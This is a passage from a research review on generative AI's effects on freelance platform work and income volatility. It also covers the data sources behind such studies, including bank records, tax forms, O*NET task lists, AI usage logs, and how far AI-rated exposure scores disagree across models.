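The 2 percent figure looks small partly because of how the researchers treated months without work. They transformed job counts with a function that resembles a logarithm but accepts zeros. Because most months here are zeros, the result isn't a percentage change in the number of jobs. Two other results from the same study give a better estimate of the decline. The chance that a writing freelancer started any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and those who did find work took 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together these imply roughly 14 percent fewer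 jobs (0.90 × 0.953 ≈ 0.86).

Teutloff and her co-authors' result also needs unpacking, because 24 percent is a fall relative to unaffected work, which was growing by 17 percent. Substitutable postings went from 100 to about 1.17 × 0.76 × 100 = 89, a fall of 11 percent. (The paper subtracts one percentage from the other and gets 7.)

### Prices and monthly earnings

Prices seem to have changed less than the number of jobs. Among writing freelancers who found work in a given month, monthly earnings fell by 5.1 percent and the number of jobs by 4.7 percent, so earnings per job were about the same. But the earnings estimate is imprecise, with a range from a 12 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The finding of no significant change in budgets in Teutloff and colleagues is also weak evidence that budgets held steady, because the central estimate is a 12 percent fall and the data are consistent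 with a fall of more than 20 percent.

Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs paid more, but those jobs were also more complex, so the higher pay doesn't mean that anyone got a raise. Suppose clients post ten blog articles at $50 and ten technical reports at $500, for an average of $275. If they stop posting eight of the articles, the average rises to $425, although no price has changed and total spending has fallen.

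A freelancer's real hourly pay can also fall while prices stay the same, because each job takes longer to win. Applicants per posting rose by 22 percent in work that AI can substitute for, relative to unaffected work. Suppose 20 people apply for each posting and clients fill a quarter of the postings. The average freelancer sends 80 proposals for each job won, which takes 13.3 hours at ten minutes each. If the job pays $600 for 20 hours of work, the platform shows $30 an hour, but the freelancer earns $18 an hour once proposal time is included. With 22 percent more applicants, that falls to about $16.50. Freelancers with good ratings need far fewer proposals, so newcomers do most of this unpaid work.

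### Writing and translation against work that gained demand

In data from Teutloff and colleagues, postings fell most for short, standard texts. Postings for "about us" pages fell by 59 percent and for real estate descriptions by 52 percent, compared with 20 percent for blog writing and 23 percent for translation between Western European languages. Postings for fiction and video scripts did not fall significantly. Most of the decline came from projects of three weeks or less.

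Translators had already lost work to earlier software. Research reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that Google Translate reduced the number of ordinary translation contracts by 13 to 20 percent but did not affect more creative translation. Demirci and her co-authors left translation out of their study for this reason.

Meanwhile, demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, and demand for machine learning work rose by about a quarter. Few translators could have moved into either field. Even in fields where AI mostly helps experts work faster, postings aimed at novices fell by about 15 percent relative to unaffected work.

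The evidence on web development conflicts. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for software, app and web work fell by 21 percent, but another study in the same review found that web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT's release. These findings could both be true if clients filled more of their postings, or if some developers left and the rest shared the work, but data on postings alone can't show whether either happened.

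### What happened in 2025 and 2026

More recent records suggest that the losses have continued. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022 and had completed 2.26 million contracts by March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, contracts per freelancer fell by 7.0 percent in the most exposed categories, such as legal translation, relative to unexposed ones. The gap was 9.6 percent in the year to March 2026. These figures probably understate the loss, because the researchers also used a logarithm adjusted for zeros and over half of the quarters had no contracts.

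The researchers also tested whether clients still pay for skill. For each quarter, they predicted a freelancer's contracts from four kinds of information: self-description, education and experience, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They fitted the model with every combination of the four and measured how much each kind changed the prediction on average.

In exposed categories, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8 percent, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. The fall is partly arithmetic, because the contributions have to add up to a smaller number of contracts. The rise for price is harder to explain that way, and clients also shifted toward cheaper freelancers. Experience may therefore be giving translators less of an advantage than it used to. However, Siddiq and Zhang had hourly rates only for March 2026, so they couldn't tell whether freelancers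 had cut their rates to stay competitive.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) finds a similar pattern in company spending, but its design is weaker. It uses payment data from Ramp, a firm that manages business expenses. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance platforms fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share for OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. But the sample contains only companies that used freelance platforms in early 2022. Many firms hire freelancers for occasional projects, so companies selected because they were hiring at one time would tend to hire less later, even without AI. The companies that had relied on platforms most spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar less they spent on freelancers, so either AI is a very cheap substitute or much of the decline had other causes.

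*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent breakdown by type of work. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the results. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, content writing fell from 1.8 to 1.3 percent of Upwork postings, while video and animation rose from 8.6 to 10 percent. Web development's share fell by 2 percentage points, and mobile development's rose by 2.3.

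These figures are shares of postings, which can grow even when the number of jobs falls. If total postings fell by a fifth, then for every 100 postings in the first year, video work would have gone from 8.6 jobs to 8. The report doesn't include totals, but according to it, content-writing postings fell more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025, which implies that the total was falling then.

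Postings that involve AI have fixed budgets 52 percent higher than similar postings that don't. Clients seem to be buying more work rather than paying more for the same work, since hourly rates are only 1.5 percent higher and freelancers on hourly contracts work 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

AI can also lower what clients will pay for a piece of work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, argues that when clients use the same tools as workers, they base the price on the shorter time the work now takes. If an article that used to take four hours and pay $80 now takes one hour and pays $25, hourly pay has risen from $20 to $25, but the writer needs more than three times as many articles to earn the same income.

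### How far AI has moved since the early studies

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

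That increase could change what clients do. Suppose a project costs $600 from a freelancer, and it costs $45 to have an agent attempt it and to check the result. A client who tries the agent first and hires a freelancer only if it fails would pay this much on average:

- At a 2.5 percent success rate, $45 + 0.975 × $600 = $630.
- At a 41.3 percent success rate, $45 + 0.587 × $600 = $397.

In 2025, clients would have done better to go straight to a freelancer. Now it makes sense to try an AI agent first, although clients who can't judge the work may still prefer a person they can hold responsible. The index measures what agents can do, not how many clients use them, so it isn't evidence that freelancers have lost two-fifths of their work.

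The 2023 estimates are a poor guide to the present, and their method is now less reliable because it needs a comparison group that AI barely affects. Data entry and video editing were reasonable choices in 2023, but if AI is now reducing demand for those too, comparing writing with them would understate the damage to writing work.

### Labeling, AI training and correction sold by the piece

Some platforms sell work in much smaller units. Data labelers mark objects in photos or sort messages by topic, and AI companies use the results to train models. Other workers choose the better of two chatbot answers, or write example answers for a chatbot to learn from. Translators correct machine translations for a per-word rate. The client or platform usually pays for each accepted item, though some AI companies pay specialists such as doctors high hourly rates.

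Growth in the work of choosing between chatbot answers doesn't show task fragmentation, because that work was never part of a larger job. Correcting machine translation is a clearer case, since translators used to translate the whole text. This change can also be skill downgrading, and *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that it may reinforce itself. As prices fall, freelancers have less time to learn and so depend more on AI. This risk is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

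Upwork postings that involve AI include slightly more distinct tasks than other postings, averaging 3.35 compared with 3.19. This is some evidence against fragmentation, at least for project work, but we can infer little from it about labeling sites, where a single project may consist of thousands of identical items.

Piece rates also leave out unpaid time. In this invented example, a worker rates chatbot answers for 40 cents each and completes 40 an hour. The platform rejects 5 percent of the ratings and doesn't pay for them. In the second week the project runs out, and the worker has to pass unpaid tests to join another.

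| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours rating answers | 20 | 8 |
| Hours searching for tasks | 5 | 6 |
| Hours on unpaid qualification tests | 3 | 6 |
| Answers accepted | 760 | 304 |
| Income | $304.00 | $121.60 |
| Pay per hour of rating | $15.20 | $15.20 |
| Pay per hour of all work | $10.86 | $6.08 |

A platform that records only time on tasks would show steady pay of $15.20 an hour, even though the worker's income fell by 60 percent and their true hourly pay, which counts time spent searching for work and taking tests, fell by 44 percent. To measure that decline, researchers need a record of those extra hours, which usually means asking workers to keep a diary or install tracking software.

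### Blind spots of platform data

A platform records only what happens on its own site. A designer whose Upwork income halves may have lost work, moved to Fiverr, or persuaded a regular client to pay directly and avoid the fees. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research that found few freelancers use several platforms, but that research was done before freelancers had AI as a reason to look elsewhere. Researchers can find some of the missing income in tax forms for contractors.

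A bigger problem is that researchers who collect profiles from a site miss accounts that freelancers have closed, and these may belong to the people who lost most. Suppose six translators earn $1,000 a month and four earn $300, for an average of $720. The four give up and close their accounts, and the other six drop to $800. The average for active accounts rises to $800, although every translator is worse off and their combined platform income has fallen by a third. Tracking only the six who stayed would show a 20 percent loss but would still miss the other four.

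Changes in who joins a platform also affect average earnings. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) describes research showing that fewer new freelancers joined text and coding work after ChatGPT's release. With fewer beginners, average earnings could rise even if nobody earned more. Average earnings could fall if laid-off staff writers turned to freelancing, because they would compete for the same jobs and push down everyone's income. Platform records wouldn't show that these writers had lost a job. In 2023 the extra competition seems to have come from fewer job postings, since Teutloff and colleagues found no increase in the total number of applications.

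Platform companies also decide what researchers can see. They can close off their data or release only the shares and averages they choose. Two of the three early studies don't name their platform, which makes them hard to repeat, and one of those platforms kept renaming skills during the study. A company can also change its fees or search rankings at any time, and the effect on freelancers' income may look like an effect of AI.

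Online freelance platforms cover few workers. Demirci and colleagues cite an estimate that 8.5 million people worldwide had found work through them by 2020, of whom 2.3 million worked full time. The 8.5 million equal only 5 percent of the US labor force, and many of them live in countries such as India, Pakistan and the Philippines.

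## Bank, tax and panel records of unstable income

A freelance platform records only the income it pays out, and employers' quarterly wage reports hide swings within the quarter. To measure how much a person's total income varies, researchers need monthly amounts from every source. Bank account records come closest to this, while payroll files, household panels and tax forms each cover part of that income. These records show that pay was already unstable for most hourly workers before generative AI, but nobody seems to have used them to test whether AI is making pay less stable.

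### Putting a number on volatility

Suppose two workers each earn $48,000 a year. One earns $4,000 every month, and the other alternates between $6,000 and $2,000. Annual data show no difference between them, but the coefficient of variation does:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of monthly income ÷ average monthly income

The alternating income is always $2,000 above or below its $4,000 average, so its standard deviation is $2,000 and its coefficient of variation is 0.5. The steady income has a coefficient of zero.

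The coefficient doesn't depend on the order of the months. Someone who earns $2,000 a month through June and $6,000 a month from July also scores 0.5, although that looks more like a promotion than an unstable job. Researchers can tell the two apart by calculating the percentage change from each month to the next, or by counting large drops. In the table, a large drop is a fall of at least 20 percent, the threshold that CEPR, a US think tank, uses for a dip in working hours.

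| | Steady | Alternating, starting high | Low until June, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | $48,000 | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median size of monthly change | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Large drops, out of 11 monthly changes | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Ordinary percentage changes are larger for a rise than for the reverse fall. Going from $6,000 to $2,000 is a 67 percent fall, but going back is a 200 percent rise, so the median change for the alternating worker would be 200 percent if the year began with a low month. The "arc" percentage change divides the difference by the average of the two months, which gives 100 percent in both directions. It also works when one of the months has no income, which matters for freelancers.

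### Hours, pay rates, bonuses and gaps

Ganong, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Earnings Instability*, produced the most detailed US estimates. They used a payroll company's records from 2010 to 2023, with 2 to 4 million workers at any time, and separately examined paychecks deposited in accounts at Chase, a large US bank. The payroll records show how much pay changed from one month to the next while people stayed in the same job:

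| | All workers | Hourly | Salaried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in which pay changed | 70% | 92% | 35% |
| Median size of change | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| Change exceeded in a quarter of months | 17% | 21% | 6% |
| Months in which the hourly wage or base salary changed | 10% | 12% | 7% |

Hourly workers' pay varies because their hours change, not because employers change their hourly rate. Their hours changed in 90 percent of months. Salaried workers' pay mostly changes when they get a bonus or commission.

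Bonuses can make a good job look unstable. If someone earns $4,000 a month plus an extra $4,000 in December, their monthly pay has a coefficient of variation of 0.26. A worker whose pay alternates between about $3,230 and $5,440 has the same coefficient and the same annual income, but has to manage on the lower amount for six months of the year. For this reason, Ganong and colleagues prefer the median monthly change, which is zero for the worker with the bonus.

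Some variation in hours is welcome, as when a parent works less during the school holidays, but several explanations of this kind accounted for little of the volatility. Removing the estimated effect of unpaid leave lowered the median change for full-time hourly workers from 6 to 5 percent. Men and women had similar volatility whether or not they had children, and seasonal patterns explained at most 13 percent of the variation in hourly workers' pay changes.

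Employers seem to matter more. If a restaurant needs 30 fewer hours in a month, it might cut four cooks by 10 hours each and give a fifth cook 10 more. Individual schedules then change by a total of 50 hours, and 30 of those, or 60 percent, were needed to make the cut. The average share in the payroll data was 42 percent, and by two other methods, changes in the employer's total hours account for around half of a typical hourly worker's volatility. The rest includes managers' scheduling decisions and shifts that colleagues swap by choice, so the share that workers didn't want is unclear. But workers leave volatile jobs more often, and the researchers calculate that a typical hourly worker would give up 4 to 11 percent of their income to have a salaried worker's stability.

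These estimates leave out gaps between jobs. Ganong and colleagues wanted to study pay within continuing employment, so they excluded months without pay and the first and last month of each job. But for a freelancer, the unpaid months between contracts may be the largest source of volatility, and a loss of clients to AI would show up there first.

### What bank accounts add

Bank records include income from several jobs, and they show what people do when that income falls. In 26 percent of months, an hourly worker's earnings changed by more than the typical balance in their checking account. Hourly workers' pay was at least 10 percent below its recent level in about 15 percent of months, and more than 30 percent below in 3 percent, according to *Earnings instability* (2025), a summary of the same research by the JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's own research group.

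Total family income varies much more than pay from one job because it also reflects job changes, tax refunds and other irregular payments. *Weathering Volatility 2.0* (2019), an earlier JPMorgan Chase Institute study of over six million families, found that volatility stayed roughly constant from 2013 to 2018. For families with median volatility, income moved by an average of 36 percent from month to month, as Bloomberg's *Big Income Swings Strain Savings Plans for Millions of Americans* reported. The institute's study is a useful baseline, but its data end four years before ChatGPT's release. Ganong and colleagues pooled all their years, so their figures don't show a trend.

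Annual data such as tax returns miss most monthly changes in income because the changes fade quickly and mostly cancel out within the year. For hourly workers, about 57 percent of a change remains after one month, 19 percent after three and 0.1 percent after twelve.

Bank records have several blind spots:

- Customers of one bank are not a random sample. People without accounts are missing, and someone who uses two banks may appear to earn only half their income.
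- A deposit doesn't include the worker's occupation or hours. Ganong and colleagues guessed whether a job was hourly from how often the pay changed, and a check against payroll records showed that the method was right 86 percent of the time. Nobody could tell a translator from an accountant this way.
- The date of a deposit may not match the date of the work. A freelancer who earns $1,500 every month but withdraws it from an online wallet once a quarter appears to earn $4,500, then nothing, then nothing. The coefficient of variation is 1.4, although the actual income is perfectly steady.

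A worker paid a steady $1,000 a week receives $4,000 in most months and $5,000 in the rest. To avoid counting this as unstable income, Ganong and colleagues used the average paycheck in each month instead of the monthly total.

### Asking households about their monthly income

The Federal Reserve asks adults every year whether their income varies from month to month. According to its *Income and Expenses*, 30 percent said in 2025 that their income varied at least occasionally, up from 28 percent in 2023. Eleven percent had struggled to pay bills because of it. Income varied for 58 percent of self-employed people and 28 percent of employees.

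Burns reported for Reuters that the survey had 13,099 respondents. With random samples of that size in both years, the margin of error for the change would be about 1.1 points, so the 2-point rise is probably real, but it could have many causes. The survey would also miss a fairly large shift in how people work. If 2 percent of adults went from employee to self-employed, and their chance of having a varying income rose from 28 to 58 percent, the national figure would rise by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

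The Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation is much more detailed. Interviewers return to the same people once a year for up to four years and ask about each month of the previous year, including jobs, hours, earnings and benefits. The survey records occupations and covers the self-employed, so researchers can distinguish a gap between contracts from a cut in hours. But it tends to miss small swings, because people remember losing a job but few can recall how many hours they worked in a slow week eleven months earlier. The data usually come out more than a year after the months they describe.

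The Current Population Survey (CPS) doesn't ask about pay often enough to measure monthly income, but it does ask about hours every month. Cai (2024), in *Labor Market Volatility and Worker Financial Wellbeing*, used data from 2005 to 2022 to follow hourly workers through four consecutive interviews. Changes in hours cause most of the volatility in hourly workers' pay, so hours are a reasonable substitute for income when studying employees, and the measure could be updated within weeks. It works poorly for freelancers, whose income can change a lot even when their hours don't.

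### Contractor income after the 2025 tax law

A US business that pays a contractor directly reports the year's total to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 1099-NEC. If the money goes through a card or a payment network, the company that handles the payment reports it on Form 1099-K instead, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC* (2026). These forms are among the few official records of freelance income, and the July 2025 tax law reduced what both cover.

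Businesses used to report any contractor they paid at least $600 in a year, a threshold that dated from 1954. For payments made since the start of 2026, the threshold is $2,000, and it will rise with inflation from 2027, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). Payment networks have to file only if someone receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions (IRS, 2025). This requirement restored an older rule and canceled a planned reduction to $600.

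In both 2025 and 2026, a hypothetical translator earns $9,000 from five direct clients, who pay $1,800 each, and $15,000 from 150 jobs on a platform that counts as a payment network. For 2025, the direct clients file five forms, which together show the $9,000. For 2026, no form reports any of the translator's $24,000. If one client had paid the whole $9,000, a form would still report it. The higher threshold therefore removes the most income from the records where work is most fragmented.

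The IRS's *Calendar Year Projections of Information and Withholding Documents for the United States* (2025) projects 13.3 million Forms 1099-K in 2026, down from the 33.5 million the IRS had projected a year earlier. Most of the difference is forms that the canceled rule would have added. The $2,000 threshold, in contrast, removes forms that businesses were already filing. Resourceful Finance Pro's *IRS Proposes Raising 1099 Threshold to $2,000* reports an IRS estimate of roughly 50 million fewer forms in 2027, but this includes forms for rents, gambling winnings and other payments as well as contractor income.

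Contractor income reported by clients will fall from 2025 to 2026 even if nobody earns less. Researchers can correct for this by dropping payments under $2,000 from the earlier years, but then the whole series omits the smallest contracts. Freelancers still owe tax on these payments, so the income should appear on their own returns, but researchers will have no client reports to check it against.

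Even complete forms would not measure income volatility, since they give one total per payer per year. They also take one to two years to become available for research, according to Beech. The new forms include an occupation code, but only for tipped jobs.

### The study nobody has done

No published study appears to have tested whether AI makes people's monthly income more volatile. Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers in fields exposed to AI get fewer contracts, which suggests that it might, but they did not measure monthly income.

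*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) measures income volatility among people who do online tasks such as labeling data for AI. It calculates the coefficient of variation of each worker's platform earnings over three months, counting missing months as zero. The largest group had a coefficient above 1, which over three months means that more than half of a worker's platform income arrived in a single month. This is good evidence that this kind of work is unstable, but AI created much of the work, and the paper does not compare these earnings with what the workers earned before.

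Average earnings by occupation, the usual outcome in research on AI and pay, can't show whether individual workers' incomes are unstable. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) builds such averages from CPS data up to August 2025. If two designers each alternate between earning $2,000 and $6,000 a month, and one has a high month whenever the other has a low one, their average is $4,000 every month and doesn't show the swings.

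The Federal Reserve's survey now asks the same people about income stability and AI use. In 2025 it asked about generative AI at work for the first time, and one in four workers had used it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Simply comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading, though, because users probably have more stable incomes for reasons unrelated to AI. People with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use AI as those with only a high school diploma, and they are also more likely to have a steady salary.

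A proper study would link three kinds of information about each person: their occupation before ChatGPT's release, their monthly income from all sources since well before then, including months with no income, and whether they, their employer or their clients use AI. It would keep people classified under their original occupation even if they changed jobs, for example from designer to waiter. Such moves could matter a great deal, since Ganong and colleagues found that pay was most volatile in hotels and restaurants and least volatile in finance, professional services and information, where many of the jobs exposed to AI are.

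In the US, a bank could survey a sample of its customers about their jobs and AI use and, with their consent, link the answers to their accounts. Denmark already has most of the data such a study would need for employees. Humlum and Vestergaard could use the data from their chatbot study to calculate how much each person's pay varied before and after November 2022.

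## Task databases, job postings and AI usage logs

Researchers studying AI's effect on income or any other part of a job need to know whose work AI affects. Pay records rarely include this information, so most researchers add AI exposure scores, which are built from lists of each occupation's tasks. Errors in the lists or scores carry over into the results. Job postings and logs of chatbot use are more current, but postings cover only vacancies and logs cover only AI users.

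### How O\*NET describes an occupation

In the US, the task lists nearly always come from O\*NET, which contains more than 20,000 task statements (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025, *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*). A travel agent's tasks, for example, include computing the cost of a trip and collecting payment. O\*NET rates each task's importance, from 1 to 5, and its relevance, which is the share of people in the job who consider the task part of it. It also rates each occupation's skills, knowledge, abilities and working conditions.

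Much of this information comes from questionnaires filled in by workers at randomly sampled businesses, according to O\*NET. Where such workers are hard to find, experts supply the ratings instead. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) requires an expert to have at least a year in the occupation and five years' experience of it as a worker, trainer or supervisor. Experts rated about a quarter of occupations, according to *Summary Brief ONET* (2020).

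O\*NET's *Data Collection Overview* now also lists job postings, machine learning and AI used alongside human experts as sources. That could cause problems for research on AI, because the same model might help describe an occupation and then rate how exposed it is to AI.

The age of a given rating is hard to determine. O\*NET's *Occupation Update Summary* lists updates in 2025 for all 923 occupations in its data collection program, but an update can be as small as a new job title. Release 28.0 added or renewed task ratings for only 90 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. At 90 a year, renewing the ratings for all 923 would take about ten years.

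Meisenbacher and his co-authors found that the oldest data in the version they used were from 2006, too early to reflect any effect of generative AI. They also found an average of 71 observations per occupation. If 71 people answer a yes-or-no question and about half say yes, the margin of error is 12 percentage points, so an occupation could easily fall on the wrong side of the New York Fed's 50 percent cutoff for college jobs.

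The European Commission's equivalent of O\*NET is ESCO, a classification of occupations and skills. ESCO covers skills in more detail, which is why Meisenbacher and colleagues linked the two.

### From ten tasks to an exposure score

The most widely used exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *AI Exposure Scores*. People and GPT-4 rated tasks using the half-the-time test that Ahn and Carollo also used. In the version that most studies use, a task gets a weight of 1 if a language model alone is enough to pass the test, 0.5 if passing would also take additional software, and 0 otherwise.

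The table applies these weights to an invented human resources officer who spends four hours a week on each of ten tasks. The last column gives the years of schooling each task requires, which are not part of the score.

| Task | Exposure | Weight | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write job advertisements | Direct | 1 | 14 |
| Summarize applications | Direct | 1 | 14 |
| Draft staff policies | Direct | 1 | 17 |
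| Write offer and rejection letters | Direct | 1 | 12 |
| Analyze staff turnover | With software | 0.5 | 17 |
| Schedule interviews | With software | 0.5 | 12 |
| Update staff records | With software | 0.5 | 12 |
| Interview candidates | None | 0 | 15 |
| Settle disputes | None | 0 | 16 |
| Show new staff around | None | 0 | 11 |

If all tasks count equally, the officer's score is:

(4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.55

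Suppose AI halves the time that the seven exposed tasks take, so the same work fits into 26 hours instead of 40. The score is 0.55 however employers respond. One employer might have the officer spend the other 14 hours on interviews and disputes, which would probably make the job better. Another might cut the officer's week to 26 hours, a third might move the drafting to a freelancer paid per document, and a fourth might never buy the software.

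Researchers can compare AI exposure with O\*NET's ratings of working conditions, but the results are also inconclusive. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) did this for 754 occupations, using 21 ratings of hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of freedom to make decisions. More exposed occupations had better conditions on average, mostly because they involve less physical work. Once Yu adjusted for physical demands, training and wages, the overall link between working conditions and exposure to language models was no longer statistically significant.

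Before these adjustments, people in exposed occupations also had more say over their tasks and priorities. They may therefore have more autonomy to lose, but a single set of ratings can't show whether their autonomy is declining.

### Logs of what people use AI for

AI companies can see which tasks people actually bring to their products. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analyzed 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. They used a language model to match each conversation to O\*NET's work activities, then calculated an "AI applicability score" for each occupation by adding up the contributions of its activities:

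contribution = activity's weight in the occupation × share of conversations in which the AI completed the task × share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity

An activity with a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 if the AI completes the task 90 percent of the time and can handle a moderate part in half of the conversations. Activities that make up less than 0.05 percent of use contribute nothing.

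Tomlinson and colleagues did this separately for what the user wanted and what the AI did. When someone asks how to fix a printer, for example, the user's activity is repairing equipment and the AI's is teaching. The distinction gives some idea of whether AI helps with a task or takes it over, which matters more for job quality than the overall score.

Anthropic matches conversations with its AI model, Claude, to O\*NET tasks. Anthropic (2026) estimated how much of a worker's day Claude could do successfully by weighting each task by the time it takes and by Claude's success rate. Data entry workers have one of the highest estimates, even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the conversations, because one of those two takes up most of their day.

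The main weakness of these logs is that AI users are not a random sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical tasks account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude, but those occupations employ only 3.4 percent of US workers. Food preparation workers are 8.8 percent of the workforce and account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

Yin and Ogut estimated the effect of AI exposure on employment several times, changing only the source of the usage data. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, and switching from Anthropic's consumer data to its business data reversed the estimate's sign. When they reweighted the data to match the workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 42 percent with Copilot data and by 93 percent with Anthropic's.

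Usage also changes quickly. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations on Claude's website and app between November 2025 and February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more work now happens in long sessions where an agent does most of it.

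People who lose work to AI won't necessarily appear in AI usage logs. If a company dismisses its copywriter and the marketing manager starts writing the copy with Claude, the logs record a successful writing task but nothing about the copywriter.

Surveys can cover people and firms that don't use AI. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The answers help track adoption by industry, but the share of firms that use AI can be very different from the share of workers those firms employ. If nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one with 910 employees does, 10 percent of firms use it, but that firm employs 91 percent of the workers. A firm's answer also doesn't show which employees use AI or what happened to their duties. The Bureau's household survey on AI use covers individuals, but Yin and Ogut warn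 that the samples in such surveys are often too small to give reliable rates for detailed occupations.

### Whether AI takes the more educated part of a job

Anthropic has used its logs to estimate whether the tasks people bring to Claude are the more skilled or the less skilled part of each job. O\*NET doesn't record how much education a task needs, so the researchers trained a model to predict it from the task's wording. Legal secretaries typically need 12 years of schooling, for example, but the model predicts 17.7 years for searching for relevant laws and court decisions, because that task resembles lawyers' work.

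The average task in the US economy needs 13.2 years of schooling by this method, and the average task that people use Claude for needs 14.4. If AI took over all the tasks it is used for, the work left for people would therefore need less education on average. Technical writers would no longer analyze developments in their field but would keep tasks like drawing sketches. Travel agents would lose trip planning and keep ticketing and payments. The work left for real estate managers would instead need more education, because they would lose record-keeping and keep negotiations.

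The calculation assumes that a task disappears from the job once people use AI for it. Suppose the human resources officer uses AI to write advertisements, summarize applications, draft policies and analyze turnover. These tasks need 15.5 years of schooling on average, and the other six need 13. Removing the four tasks lowers the average for the job from 14 years to 13. But if AI only halves the time they take, and the officer splits the 8 hours saved between interviews and disputes, the average across the 40-hour week is:

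(8 × 15.5 + 24 × 13 + 4 × 15 + 4 × 16) ÷ 40 = 14

The job needs as much education as before. If the employer cuts the week to 32 hours instead, the average falls to 13.6. The result depends on how the employer uses the time saved, which neither O\*NET nor the logs record.

A task also counts as covered if it appears in as few as 15 of a million sampled conversations, which is very weak evidence that people will stop doing it. Claude succeeded in about two-thirds of college-level conversations on its website and app, so someone still has to check the answers and redo the failures. Anthropic suggests that this could make skilled workers more valuable.

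Some of the people in the logs don't hold the job whose tasks they are doing. A family planning its own vacation with Claude may be doing a travel agent's task. This could still hurt travel agents by taking away customers, rather than by leaving them with the dull part of the work.

Finally, schooling is an imperfect measure of skill. In Anthropic's example, an electrician connecting wires to a circuit breaker would be doing expert work under Autor and Thompson's theory, but the task needs little schooling according to the model. The calculation is good for finding occupations worth studying, but it is not evidence that skill downgrading has happened.

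### Scores that depend on the rater

Researchers often ask AI models to rate how exposed tasks are to AI, but the ratings vary widely between models. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three recent models the same tasks and instructions, which were based on Eloundou and colleagues' rule. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent. For example, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

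In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 percent across models when the comparison included GPT-4. In US county data, the estimated effect of exposure on employment was significantly negative with one model's ratings but positive and insignificant with another's.

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found an even wider range in Britain, where the share of highly exposed jobs ran from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent across nine AI models. The models' rankings of occupations by exposure were much more consistent than their estimates of its level. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different set of instructions and found broadly similar results across three models, so the disagreement may partly come from the way Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure.

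Two models can rank occupations in the same order but score them differently, which can change how researchers group workers if they use fixed cutoffs. Suppose one model scores three occupations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If "highly exposed" means a score of at least 0.5, one occupation qualifies under the first model and all three under the second. Studies that divide occupations into equal groups by rank, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, should be less sensitive to the choice of rater than studies that use fixed cutoffs, as Ahn and Carollo did with their four bands.

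Ranks are not completely stable either, especially over time. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared ratings from older and newer versions of the same AI models. The older versions scored tasks about 0.1 lower. For whole jobs, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.54 for one model family and 0.36 for another. Some of the difference is probably progress in AI and some of it noise, and the two are hard to separate.

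Scores also differ depending on whether they measure what AI could do or what people use it for. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations between Eloundou and colleagues' score and Anthropic's measure of observed use, so each accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. A finding is much more convincing when it holds with several scores rather than just one.

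### Wage growth in occupations where AI is useful

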